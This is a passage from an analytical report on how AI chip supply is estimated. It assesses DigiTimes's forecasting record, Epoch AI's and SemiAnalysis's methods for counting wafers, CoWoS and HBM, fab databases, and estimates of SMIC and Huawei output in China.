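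The research arm's forecast was consistent but, by the newsroom's later account, much too low. If TSMC ends 2026 at 130,000 wpm, the forecast will have been about a third short. The analysts had expected Nvidia's growth to slow and American export controls to cut shipments to China, and they thought a shortage in 2026 was relatively unlikely. They published these assumptions, so readers can see what went wrong, whereas the July news story gives no comparable reasoning for its figure of 200,000.

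By November 2026 the research arm was far more optimistic. DigiTimes's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecast shipments of 26 million high-end AI accelerators for cloud computing in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, or about 22.3 million. The newsroom's figures imply 1.98 million wafers, so each wafer would yield about 11 chips. This is plausible for very large packages. At six times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, at most 13 fit on a wafer by area alone. The research arm and the newsroom therefore roughly agree on 2027, though some of those chips may use TSMC packaging other than CoWoS.

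### The record on Apple products

In 2012 the technology journalist Harry McCracken compared 25 DigiTimes stories about Apple, published between August 2006 and January 2012, with what Apple went on to do. In his TIME article, *Fact-Checking Digitimes, the Taiwanese Apple Rumor Source That Keeps Crying 'Wolf!'*, he judged 16 mostly or completely wrong, five largely right and four still open. The wrong stories included reports of a laptop with an AMD processor, a touch-screen iMac and an iPhone with a built-in projector. McCracken warned that the sample might not be representative.

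The final score was somewhat better than the one McCracken published. Later in 2012, Apple fulfilled three of the four open predictions more or less as described, releasing a thin 15-inch MacBook Pro, a small iPad and a fourth-generation iPad. It never released the fourth product, a television set. That makes eight of the 25 predictions roughly right. Two of the 16 failures were wrong only about the date, as the iPhone's gyroscope and the iPad's high-resolution screen both arrived about a year later than predicted.

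Two of the stories came from Commercial Times, and both were wrong. The research arm was slightly more accurate than the newsroom, though there are very few cases to compare. Its analyst at the time, Mingchi Kuo, correctly described a coming 11.6-inch MacBook Air and correctly cast public doubt on the newsroom's report that the second iPad would have an OLED screen. He also wrongly expected a small iPad by early 2011.

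DigiTimes's deputy managing editor, Joseph Chen, replied to McCracken by email, and the blog 512 Pixels published part of the reply. Chen accepted that many of the products had come late or never appeared, but denied that the paper was passing on gossip. Apple tests many ideas with its Asian suppliers, and many of the prototypes never reach the market. Chen argued that reports about them were still useful to DigiTimes's readers in the supply chain. That is a fair defence, since a company that makes screens wants to know what Apple is testing even if Apple never releases it. But DigiTimes had often written that Apple was going to release the products, not just that it was testing them.

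Something similar can happen with capacity. A chipmaker gives suppliers an estimate, the suppliers pass it on accurately, and the chipmaker then changes its plans, though the direction of the error may differ. Apple mostly dropped things it had planned, whereas TSMC raised its target for the end of 2026 from 110,000 to over 130,000, if the equipment makers are right. Reports based on supplier estimates can be too low during a boom and would probably be too high in a slump.

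McCracken's finding about timing matters more for capacity than for gadgets. A year's error about an iPad screen is small, but if TSMC took a year longer than planned to get from 130,000 to 200,000 wpm, a forecast for the end of 2027 could be up to 70,000 wafers a month too high. McCracken also found that mundane rumours came true more often than surprising ones. This suggests capacity stories may be more reliable, since most of them report that a growing line will grow further.

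The bigger obstacle is that TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so the figures cannot be checked in the way that a prediction of a touch-screen Mac can. Later assessments of DigiTimes also cover only its Apple reports, and they are less systematic than McCracken's. MacRumors' *DigiTimes*, a running page on the paper's reports, describes its sources as often reliable and its record of interpreting them as mixed, but does not count correct and incorrect reports. The page's 2026 entries include some accurate reports made close to launch. In February DigiTimes correctly reported that a cheaper MacBook would arrive in March. In April it reported that Apple's folding iPhone was behind schedule but still due in the autumn, when Apple did take pre-orders. Suppliers were already making or preparing to make both products when the reports appeared. These are only a handful of cases, but they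 support giving more weight to capacity figures for the next few months than to those for the next few years.

### Denials, silence and the gag order

Taiwan's stock exchange provides one check on the papers. Its rules require a listed company to respond to press reports that could affect its share price, and the exchange can ask for a response. The company posts its response on a public website, the Market Observation Post System, with the name of the outlet and the claim at issue. These responses leave a dated record, but many are formulaic, attributing the numbers to the media and referring investors to the company's official announcements. The exchange also has a hard time following up on a story that cites unnamed "equipment makers", because the story doesn't identify a supplier it could ask.

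A denial is most useful when the claim is specific and concerns a named company. For example, MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, denied a reported link with Intel in May 2026, according to a headline in DigiTimes's *TSMC updates*. A capacity figure is harder to deny without giving the correct one. TSMC usually says that it does not comment on market rumours, whether the reports are true or false. If it denied only the false ones, its silence about the rest would in effect confirm them.

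Rival papers sometimes contradict each other. In February 2025, after rumours that Nvidia was cutting its CoWoS orders, Nomad76's *TSMC Reserves 70% of 2025 CoWoS-L Capacity for NVIDIA* relayed an Economic Daily News report that orders had surged. A clearer case came in June 2026, when the Korean paper ETNews reported, from anonymous sources, that TSMC could start mass production of chip packaging on rectangular panels, instead of round wafers, as early as 2027. The same day, TechNews' *韓媒曝台積電 PLP 最快 2027 年量產，台灣業界質疑時程太早，仍以 CoPoS 為首要重點* (2026) cited unnamed Taiwanese industry sources who thought that was too early. ETNews may have mistaken trial production for mass production, since TrendForce (2026) gives a schedule of a small pilot line in 2026, trial production in 2027 and mass production in 2028 or 2029.

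TSMC calls its panel method CoPoS (chip on panel on substrate). On 30 June 2026 Chen (2026), in *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*, reported in the headline that the whole supply chain was under a gag order. The claim appears to rest on DigiTimes alone, and TSMC has not confirmed it. Suppliers would have good reason to obey such an order, because a small toolmaker that lost TSMC's trust could lose much of its business. Chen (2026), in *How TSMC quietly turned its supply chain into a 'second fleet'*, describes how TSMC has brought Taiwanese makers of equipment, materials and chemicals into advanced production through joint development, joint testing and long-term partnerships.

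But ten days after the gag-order report, equipment makers were giving DigiTimes year-by-year CoWoS figures and complaining about TSMC's ordering. The order may have covered only CoPoS, or some suppliers may have ignored it. A gag order could still affect the figures without any visible change in the reporting. The suppliers most dependent on TSMC, which may also be the best informed, would have the most reason to stop talking. Reporters would then rely more on companies with less to lose or with a grievance, and the stories would still credit "supply chain sources" without showing how many people had talked.

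## Estimates calculated from company accounts and chip designs

Listed companies must publish accounts every quarter, even if their suppliers won't talk to reporters. Analysts can combine those accounts with the design of each AI chip to estimate how much of each component went into that chip. Epoch AI offers the most open version of this method, with free data for every quarter of 2024 and 2025. Its *AI chip components documentation* lists the three components covered: logic wafers of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm generations, CoWoS wafers and HBM.

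Epoch AI estimates how much of each component the world produced in a quarter and, separately, how much Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the four designers' share, and subtracting the second from the first gives the amount with no identified user.

### From TSMC's revenue to a wafer count

TSMC does not disclose how many 3 nm wafers it ships, but it does publish their share of its wafer revenue. TSMC (2025) put that share at 22% for the first quarter of 2025, and Epoch puts the revenue from 3 nm wafers at $4.87 billion. Taking 22% of TSMC's total revenue of $25.53 billion, instead of its wafer revenue, would give $5.6 billion, which is 15% too high.

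Epoch assumes that TSMC sells a 3 nm wafer for $20,000, which gives

$4.87 billion ÷ $20,000 ≈ 244,000 wafers.

TSMC does not publish its prices, so Epoch's estimate ranges from 221,000 wafers at $22,000 each to 286,000 at $17,000 each. This gap of 65,000 wafers comes entirely from the price and is over a quarter of the central estimate. Rounding in TSMC's 22% figure adds an error of only about 2% either way.

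SemiAnalysis estimated about 215,000 wafers for the same quarter. If TSMC earned $4.87 billion from them, the average price was about $22,700, above the top of Epoch's range. The same division gives $21,200 for the second quarter, $22,100 for the third and $20,800 for the fourth. If SemiAnalysis's wafer counts are right, Epoch's price of $20,000 is a little low. Epoch suggests that its fixed price may explain the difference, since TSMC makes several versions of 3 nm and may charge customers different prices. Epoch also uses a different price, about $19,000, when it estimates what the chip designers spent on components. That price would raise its first-quarter count to 256,000.

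Epoch estimates the worldwide total by dividing TSMC's 244,000 wafers by the company's share of advanced production, which analysts often put at 90%. This gives 271,000 wafers. Epoch warns that the 90% may include the older 7 nm generation, and it considers shares from 85% to 95%. Combining the highest and lowest shares and prices gives a range of 233,000 to 337,000 wafers.

This method counts wafers that TSMC has finished and billed, so it measures output rather than capacity. The two were close in 2025, when demand was strong. In 2023, when TSMC was using less than 70% of the capacity of the production lines most similar to the H100's, a revenue-based count would have missed over 30% of that capacity.

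### Sizing the HBM market

The memory makers do not consistently report HBM revenue, but they give partial figures. SK Hynix has disclosed that HBM made up about 30% of its revenue from DRAM, the ordinary type of computer memory from which HBM is built, in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Micron reported more than $1 billion of HBM revenue in its second fiscal quarter of 2025 and nearly $2 billion two quarters later. Epoch scales figures like these up to the whole market:

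global HBM market = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ that supplier's market share.

The market shares come from Counterpoint Research. If a supplier earns $1.5 billion from HBM in a quarter and Counterpoint estimates its share at 20%, the estimated market is $7.5 billion. The market is worth $8.3 billion if the true share is 18% and $6.8 billion if it is 22%.

The calculation may also be circular. Counterpoint must estimate the size of the whole market before it can calculate a supplier's share. If it used the same revenue figure for the supplier, dividing that figure by the share simply gives back Counterpoint's own total. Epoch acknowledges that its quarterly figures rely heavily on Counterpoint and has more confidence in its yearly totals. The quarters add up to $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025, close to Micron's public estimates of $18 billion and $35 billion. Epoch checked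 its quarterly estimates against those totals when choosing them, so the match is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it would otherwise be.

For CoWoS supply there are no accounts to start from, and Epoch interpolates between year-end capacity figures from the trade press and TrendForce.

### From chips sold to components used

The demand side starts with the number of chips. Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits this between chip models using comments from Nvidia's earnings calls, then divides each part by an estimated price. The design of each chip turns the count into components:

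logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM cost = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield.

Yield is the fraction of units that pass testing. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because the logic dies and memory in a failed package are lost too.

For example, a million chips at 16 packages per wafer and a packaging yield of 95% need about 65,800 CoWoS wafers. Raising the yield to 99% cuts this to 63,100, while fitting only 14 packages on a wafer raises it to 75,200. The estimate therefore depends more on the number of packages per wafer, which Epoch works out from its own estimate of the interposer's size, than on the yield. The memory estimate depends most on price. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, and Epoch puts the general price of HBM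 at between $10 and $20 a gigabyte. At the same 95% yield, the memory for a million B300s would cost between $3.0 billion and $6.1 billion.

Next, Epoch dates the use of components earlier than the sale of the chips, because a chip sold in April probably used packaging capacity in February. It assigns two-thirds of a quarter's CoWoS and HBM use to the previous quarter. For logic wafers, it assumes a lag of 10 weeks in its full methodology, 12 weeks in its list of frequently asked questions and 16 weeks in a shorter account. Epoch counts the 10 weeks from the completion of the wafer, which may explain part of the difference. In the full methodology, the four designers' share of CoWoS in 2025 is about 87% and their share of advanced logic is about 10%, compared with over 90% and about 12% in the shorter account. Epoch's assumptions can thus change its results by a few percentage points.

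Unsold chips use components too. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Accounts value inventory at what it cost to make, so Epoch divides this figure by an estimated production cost per chip to estimate the number of chips. Epoch could test its cost estimate in 2025, when Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, a chip it made for China, after the United States restricted their export. Epoch estimated that this was 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that independent reports gave.

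The chip counts are harder to test, but two companies have disclosed totals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million from its successor, Blackwell, not counting sales to China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million for Hopper, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million for Blackwell, 15% too low. Errors like these cause proportional errors in the wafer and memory estimates.

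Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon was much further off. Amazon publishes no revenue for its Trainium2 chip, so Epoch estimated 2.5 million chips from satellite images of two data centres and company statements about them. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that the number was 1.4 million, and Epoch corrected its figure the following month. Morgan Stanley had forecast in February 2025, based on allocations of CoWoS wafers, that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. That forecast fits Amazon's total well and was more accurate than Epoch's calculation from public evidence.

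Google's chips, called TPUs, fall between these two cases. Broadcom, which helps design them and orders them from TSMC, publishes its revenue from AI chips but does not break it down by customer. Although Epoch's method starts from company accounts, its estimates of which TPU models were in production rely heavily on conversations with experts and analysts. In January 2026, expert feedback led Epoch to raise its estimate of the TPUs' total computing power by 36%, but its estimate of their number by only 5%.

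| Step | What companies publish | What analysts estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers made | TSMC's wafer revenue by generation | Price per wafer, TSMC's share of world output |
| HBM made | Partial revenue figures from SK Hynix and Micron, Micron's view of the yearly market | Suppliers' market shares |
| CoWoS capacity | No figure in wafers | Year-end capacity |
| Chips made | Revenue of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, occasional totals from Nvidia and Amazon | Prices, mix of models, share of stock that consists of AI chips |
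| Components per chip | Memory per chip | Yields, packages per wafer, memory prices |

### How far the estimates agree

Epoch's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm wafers were higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025, by 13%, 6%, 11% and 4%. For the whole year, Epoch estimated 1.28 million wafers and SemiAnalysis 1.19 million, a difference of 8%. If the errors were random, Epoch's estimate should have been lower in some quarters. Using a wafer price that is slightly too low would make Epoch's estimates consistently higher.

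Epoch AI compares its CoWoS results with estimates from the bank JPMorgan. For Nvidia in 2024, Epoch estimates 187,000 wafers and JPMorgan 192,000. For AMD, Epoch estimates 49,000 in 2024 and 55,000 in 2025, while JPMorgan estimates 45,000 and 52,000. The estimates differ by less than 10%, which is small for figures that Nvidia, AMD and TSMC don't publish.

The figures for Google's chips are much further apart. Epoch estimates 51,000 wafers in 2024 and 81,000 in 2025, while JPMorgan estimates 70,000 and 96,000. JPMorgan counts everything Broadcom orders, which may include chips for other customers such as Meta. But Meta spent about $1 billion with Broadcom in 2024, compared with the $7 billion to $7.5 billion that Epoch attributes to Google. If Meta's chips needed as many CoWoS wafers per dollar as Google's, they would account for about 7,000 of the 19,000 wafers separating the 2024 estimates.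 The rest of the gap must have another cause, such as different assumptions about how many TPUs were made or how many packages fit on a wafer. JPMorgan does not publish its method, so outsiders cannot tell which. Global Semi Research estimates about 80,000 wafers for Google in 2025, almost the same as Epoch.

The estimates agree best for Nvidia, which discloses the most about its AI chips in its accounts, and less well for Google, whose spending analysts have to infer from another company's revenue.

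The demand calculation also provides a check on the press's capacity figures. Epoch puts Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2025 at 377,000 wafers, or 58.5% of supply, which makes the supply about 644,000. The four designers' 87% share comes to 560,000 wafers, or about 47,000 a month. If Epoch's chip counts and designs are roughly right, the industry must have been able to package at least that many. A report that average capacity in 2025 was only 35,000 wafers a month would conflict with the number of chips sold. But the check cannot catch a capacity figure that is too high, because chip sales don't reflect unused capacity. It also applies to the whole industry, not just TSMC, since Amkor and SPIL packaged some of the chips.

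Epoch runs its calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from their ranges, and reports the middle 90% of the results. For 2025 as a whole, the four designers used more CoWoS than existed in almost none of the runs, and more HBM than existed in about 5%. Estimates for individual quarters are less reliable. In the first quarter of 2025, the central estimate of the designers' share of CoWoS was 99%, so many runs gave an impossible share above 100%. The ranges also cover only the errors Epoch thought of. Its later reworking of the data-centre evidence on Trainium2 gives a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million chips, with Amazon's true figure near the bottom.

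### The model that SemiAnalysis sells

SemiAnalysis covers more chips than Epoch and forecasts further ahead, but its calculations are private. Its *Accelerator & HBM Model* is an Excel workbook with an online dashboard, and a newsletter subscription does not include it. It covers 22 chip vendors, more than 85 products and over 60 buyers, with quarterly figures from 2021 and forecasts to 2030. An earlier version, the *Accelerator Industry Model*, covered only 2023 to 2027. SemiAnalysis sells the model mostly to chip companies, cloud companies and investors.

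SemiAnalysis estimates chip output from both supply and demand. For supply, it starts from orders for capacity (wafer starts at the foundry, packaging bookings and the memory makers' production plans) and works out how many chips they could produce. For demand, it tracks the chips actually shipped. It then reconciles the two, and says shortages first appear in the gap between them. For example, if packaging bookings would allow 500,000 chips in a quarter but only 400,000 ship, something else must have run short.

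The SemiAnalysis model is much more detailed than anything Epoch publishes. For each chip it gives wafers by generation and foundry, package size, packages per wafer and yields. It covers packaging at TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Amkor and ASE's SPIL, and HBM wafer starts at SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch has to estimate these inputs from public reports. SemiAnalysis describes its sources only as primary research. Outsiders cannot see who supplied the booking figures, how independent the demand and supply estimates are, or which one SemiAnalysis adjusts when they disagree. The model's sales page gives no error ranges and no record of how past forecasts turned out. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, note the same problem with SemiAnalysis's model of data centres, which is not available for public analysis.

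SemiAnalysis publishes some of its results in its newsletter. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) forecast that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They credit their charts of demand for 3 nm wafers only to SemiAnalysis's own models, but readers can sometimes work out an unpublished input. Chiam and colleagues estimate that smartphone makers will use 437,000 of these wafers in 2026, and that moving a quarter of them to AI would allow about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. A quarter of 437,000 is about 109,000 wafers, so each wafer would supply about 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs. Non-subscribers cannot separate the effects of die size and yield on the Rubin figure, or tell whether it allows for companion chips.

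Anyone can rerun Epoch's calculation with a different wafer price and see the effect. A SemiAnalysis figure may well be more accurate, because the company has sources Epoch lacks, but non-subscribers can't check the calculation behind it.

### Memory without an American buyer

Comparing supply with demand can also show where something is missing. In the last quarter of 2024, the four chip designers Epoch tracks used about 64% of the world's HBM. The other 36% (38% in Epoch's FAQ) was worth about $2.65 billion in a market of $7.5 billion. This remainder is everything Epoch could not assign, including purchases by companies it does not track, memory in storage and error.

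Chinese stockpiling is a likely explanation for much of it. TechNode's *Huawei and Baidu stockpile Samsung HBM chips as US export restrictions loom* (2024) relayed a Reuters report that Chinese companies had been buying more since the start of the year and had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of advanced HBM to the whole of China for the first time, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from a Washington think tank. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* gives SemiAnalysis's estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in the month between the announcement of the rules and their start. Epoch assumes that these were mostly 16-gigabyte stacks at $12 to $15 a gigabyte:

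7 million × 16 × $12 to $15 ≈ $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion.

That is between half and just under two-thirds of the residual.

The 36% is weaker evidence than the dollar amounts. By Epoch's figures, the four designers used between 64% and 68% of HBM throughout 2024, so about a third of the memory had no identified buyer in any quarter, including those long before the rush in December. The value of this memory rose from $1.6 billion or $1.8 billion in the third quarter to $2.65 billion in the fourth, then dropped to about $940 million in the first quarter of 2025, when the controls were in force. The four designers' use grew by only about $0.7 billion between those last two quarters, so they cannot have absorbed all the memory that had been going elsewhere.

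A residual is the difference between two large estimates, so it magnifies any error in them. If the HBM market in the fourth quarter of 2024 was worth $6.5 billion instead of $7.5 billion, and the designers used the same amount, the residual would fall from 36% to 25%. The market figure depends on the supplier market shares described above, and an error of that size is quite possible. Epoch also assigns Nvidia's stock of unused memory only to the second half of 2025, so the residual would include any memory Nvidia was holding at the end of 2024.

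Huawei's stockpile does not account for the whole 2024 residual of about $6 billion either. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts Huawei's total at 13 million stacks, which would be worth $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion at Epoch's assumed size and price. Other Chinese buyers, chip designers elsewhere that Epoch does not track and errors in the estimates would have to make up the difference. Buyers cannot be identified from the residual, and the link to China came from reporting by Reuters and SemiAnalysis, not from the accounts.

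SemiAnalysis also reported that Samsung memory was still reaching China after the ban, packaged beside a cheap logic die because the rules covered only HBM sold on its own. Epoch's residual would include such shipments. By the last quarter of 2025, the residual had fallen to about 3% of an $11.2 billion market, or roughly $340 million. Any memory still reaching China this way was therefore far less than China had bought in December 2024, unless Epoch has overestimated what the American designers used.

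## Fab databases, wafer starts and the case of China

Fab databases use data on individual factories rather than company accounts. Each row lists a fab's owner, location, products and monthly wafer capacity. TSMC publishes its revenue by technology generation, and the databases add detail to that. Chinese chipmakers disclose much less, so both the databases and their gaps matter more for estimates of China's capacity.

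### How SEMI and TechInsights compile their lists

SEMI's *World Fab Watch* is an Excel file covering more than 1,600 fabs, research sites and pilot lines. SEMI reissues it every quarter with data for the previous quarter. Its columns include each fab's address, cleanroom area, wafer size, products, monthly capacity and "geometry", the size of the features it prints. The file also gives a probability number, which matters for planned fabs, and lists when SEMI last updated each entry and what it changed.

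SEMI's analysts build the file one fab project at a time from company filings, spending plans, investor presentations and industry contacts. They fill the gaps with what SEMI calls "best-educated estimates" and benchmark the results against worldwide equipment sales statistics. For the companion *World Fab Forecast*, SEMI also questions company executives and visits sites, so the method works best where chipmakers are willing to talk.

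SEMI's world totals are consistent from one edition to the next. At the end of 2023, SEMI expected capacity to grow by 6.4% from 29.6 million wafers per month, which gives 31.5 million for 2024. A year later, according to I-Connect007's *Eighteen New Semiconductor Fabs to Start Construction in 2025*, SEMI expected 6.6% growth to 33.6 million in 2025, which also implies 31.5 million for 2024. Most of the world's capacity is in fabs that have run for years, and errors about individual fabs partly cancel out, but neither is true of a total for a few new Chinese fabs.

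TechInsights sells a rival list, *300mm Watch*, which covers only fabs that process 300 mm wafers, and the broader Semico Fab Database. It describes the methods for its market research as a whole, but not for these lists. *300mm Watch* has a column, missing from SEMI's file, that gives the rough share of each fab's capacity at each feature size the fab can print.

### Where the two lists disagree

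The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, used all three databases to map the world's chipmaking. It found none of them fully complete or accurate, and corrected them with company reports, interviews and press coverage, according to an annex to the OECD's *The chip landscape*.

Lists of the processes Samsung uses in its contract chipmaking business differ widely. On its website, Samsung offers logic processes at 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14, 28, 70, 90, 130 and 180 nm. SEMI listed it as producing at 3, 8, 9, 11 and 28 nm, and TechInsights at 3, 5, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40 and 65 nm. Only 3 and 28 nm appear in all three lists. For GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, SEMI left out three of the processes the company says it offers and added two others, including 9 nm, which is finer than any process the company lists.

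Some of these differences have harmless causes. The OECD's copy of *300mm Watch* was a year older than its copy of SEMI's file, and *300mm Watch* leaves out fabs that use smaller wafers. Process names are also partly marketing. Samsung developed its 8 nm process from its 10 nm one, so the production lines SEMI lists as 8 nm may be the ones TechInsights lists as 10 nm. Even so, only SEMI gives a figure for Samsung's 8 nm capacity.

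A more serious problem is that SEMI gives each fab a single feature size, often the smallest it can print. The OECD describes a fab that SEMI would list at 40 nm and TechInsights at 40, 65, 90 and 130 nm. Suppose this fab can process 50,000 wafers per month, a fifth of them at 40 nm. A researcher adding up 40 nm capacity from SEMI's file would count 50,000 wafers instead of 10,000. The OECD concludes that such data tend to overstate capacity at the smallest sizes. Grouping sizes into ranges reduces the error, but the ranges are too coarse to isolate a particular process, such as 28 nm logic. Neither provider breaks down a fab's wafers at a given size by kind of process.

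Planned fabs are even less certain. SEMI's list at the end of 2023 included 177 that it expected to start in 2023 or later, with "various probabilities". The OECD compared successive editions and found fabs that had gone from highly likely to on hold. The sensor maker ams-OSRAM began building in Kulim, Malaysia, in 2022. SEMI's 2023 data listed the plant as highly likely to start operating in the fourth quarter, but the company scaled back its plans in 2024, and from the third quarter of that year the data no longer listed it as opening soon. The OECD saw similar changes for Intel's fab in Magdeburg, Germany, and Samsung's in Pyeongtaek, South Korea.

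### Fabs that are not on the list

The OECD advises caution with all data on China. Chinese chipmakers have little reason to be open about their capacity while other governments worry about a glut of older chips, and data providers have sometimes added investments in Chinese fabs only after the press reported them. The OECD therefore thinks China's true capacity is probably higher than its estimate. For advanced chips, missing data makes estimates too low while SEMI's use of a single feature size makes them too high, and nobody outside the companies knows which error is larger.

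Some fabs also have a legal reason to understate what they make, because American export rules restrict certain machines according to who will use them and for what. Industry sources told CSIS that two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, had legally bought equipment that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, needed. According to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, the two firms had told American suppliers that they would use the equipment only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. A company that had told its suppliers this would be unlikely to tell SEMI something different.

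A fab's owner can be as unclear as its technology. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that a fab dedicated to AI chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, would start production by the end of the year, with two more to follow in 2026. The three could exceed the output of SMIC's comparable lines, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025). The newspaper could not establish who owned them, and Huawei denied planning fabs of its own. In the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues say they believe Huawei owns and operates them. If the newspaper was right about the size of these fabs, an estimate of China's upcoming advanced capacity that left them out could miss half of it.

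Advanced production has also spread beyond SMIC and Huawei. In February 2026, Nikkei named PengXinWei, a base for Huawei's chip development and pilot lines, and Dongguan Guangmao, which aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, expected to reach several thousand wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. An estimate of SMIC's capacity therefore no longer covers all of China's advanced production.

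### SMIC's advanced wafers

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers per month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this estimate conservative. CSIS's sources said that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 at 7 nm by the end of 2025. Nikkei's sources gave a far lower figure of fewer than 20,000 wafers for all of China's output at the 7 nm and 5 nm levels in February 2026, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

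Nikkei's figure is for output and the others are for capacity, so both could be right if SMIC's lines were less than half full. That is hard to believe, because the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to give Huawei priority. The government would have had no need to do this if lines were idle. The sources probably do disagree, by a factor of about two.

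A third estimate falls between the other two but covers more process nodes. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives capacity for 22 nm and below as 30,000 to 50,000 wafers per month in 2025, rising to 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. These figures include 14 nm wafers, so 7 nm capacity must be smaller. If SemiAnalysis's 45,000 is right, the top of the 2025 range leaves only 5,000 wafers per month for the other nodes.

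Morgan Stanley's estimate is much lower because it counts only wafers for AI chips. Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* takes the estimate from a snippet of the bank's research posted on social media. The bank expected SMIC to make 7,000 AI-chip wafers a month in 2025, mostly for Huawei, and 18,000 by 2027. If SMIC's total was 45,000, AI chips took about 16% of it. Patel and colleagues also think the share was low, because small phone processors were a better use of the lines. SMIC's AI chip output therefore depends on how it divides its wafers among products, which fab databases don't record.

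### How many chips

Estimates of how many Ascend AI chips Huawei makes come from company insiders, officials, brokers and researchers. The US government's best-known figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that Huawei's capacity for that year would be "at or below 200,000" chips, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he was answering lawmakers' concerns that China was gaining ground. Kessler's prepared testimony in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) has no figure for 2026.

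The Japanese broker Mizuho had published a much higher estimate a month earlier, which became public through TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). In September 2025 Bloomberg reported Huawei's plans, citing people familiar with them, and Gulf News ran the story as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, carried a later report citing two insiders. The table also includes Epoch AI's estimate, calculated from Huawei's supply of memory.

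| Published | Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Mizuho, in TechNode | Chips shipped, all 910 models | 700,000 | |
| June 2025 | Commerce Department, in Bloomberg Law | Production capacity, in chips | At most 200,000 | |
| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis (Patel and colleagues) | Packaged chips | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM only |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg, in Gulf News | Dies | Up to 1 million | Up to 1.6 million |
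| September 2025 | Bloomberg, in Gulf News | Packaged 910Cs | About 300,000 | 600,000 |
| December 2025 | White House estimate, cited by the House Select Committee on China | Production capacity for 910Cs | | "A few million" |
| March 2026 | Two insiders, in RTHK | Packaged 950PRs | | 750,000 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | Packaged chips, all models | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Much of the spread comes from the units. The Ascend 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two, and Bloomberg's sources described a successor with four. Huawei's plan for 2026 was 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of the successor:

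600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1.6 million dies.

Bloomberg's figures of 600,000 chips and 1.6 million dies therefore describe the same plan. In other cases the difference in units hides a disagreement. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000 chips for 2025 looks lower than Bloomberg's upper limit of a million dies, but 653,000 of those chips are 910Cs, which have two dies each. If the others have one die each, SemiAnalysis's total is 1.46 million dies, about 46% more than Bloomberg's limit.

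Estimates also differ in whether they count chips that Huawei assembled from stockpiled dies. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of export controls and used them while SMIC was still expanding. SemiAnalysis counts chips made from these dies. Bloomberg's figures include dies in Huawei's inventory and use Huawei's own assumptions about yield. Kessler's figure of 200,000 was for production capacity, which may have meant only what Huawei could make in China that year. Patel and colleagues call the figure "significantly off the mark". If it was meant to cover everything Huawei sold, it does not fit Huawei's revenue. The Financial Times put Huawei's 2025 sales of AI chips at $7.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). That would be $37,500 each for 200,000 chips,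 while Morgan Stanley's price for a 910C is 110,000 yuan, about $15,000.

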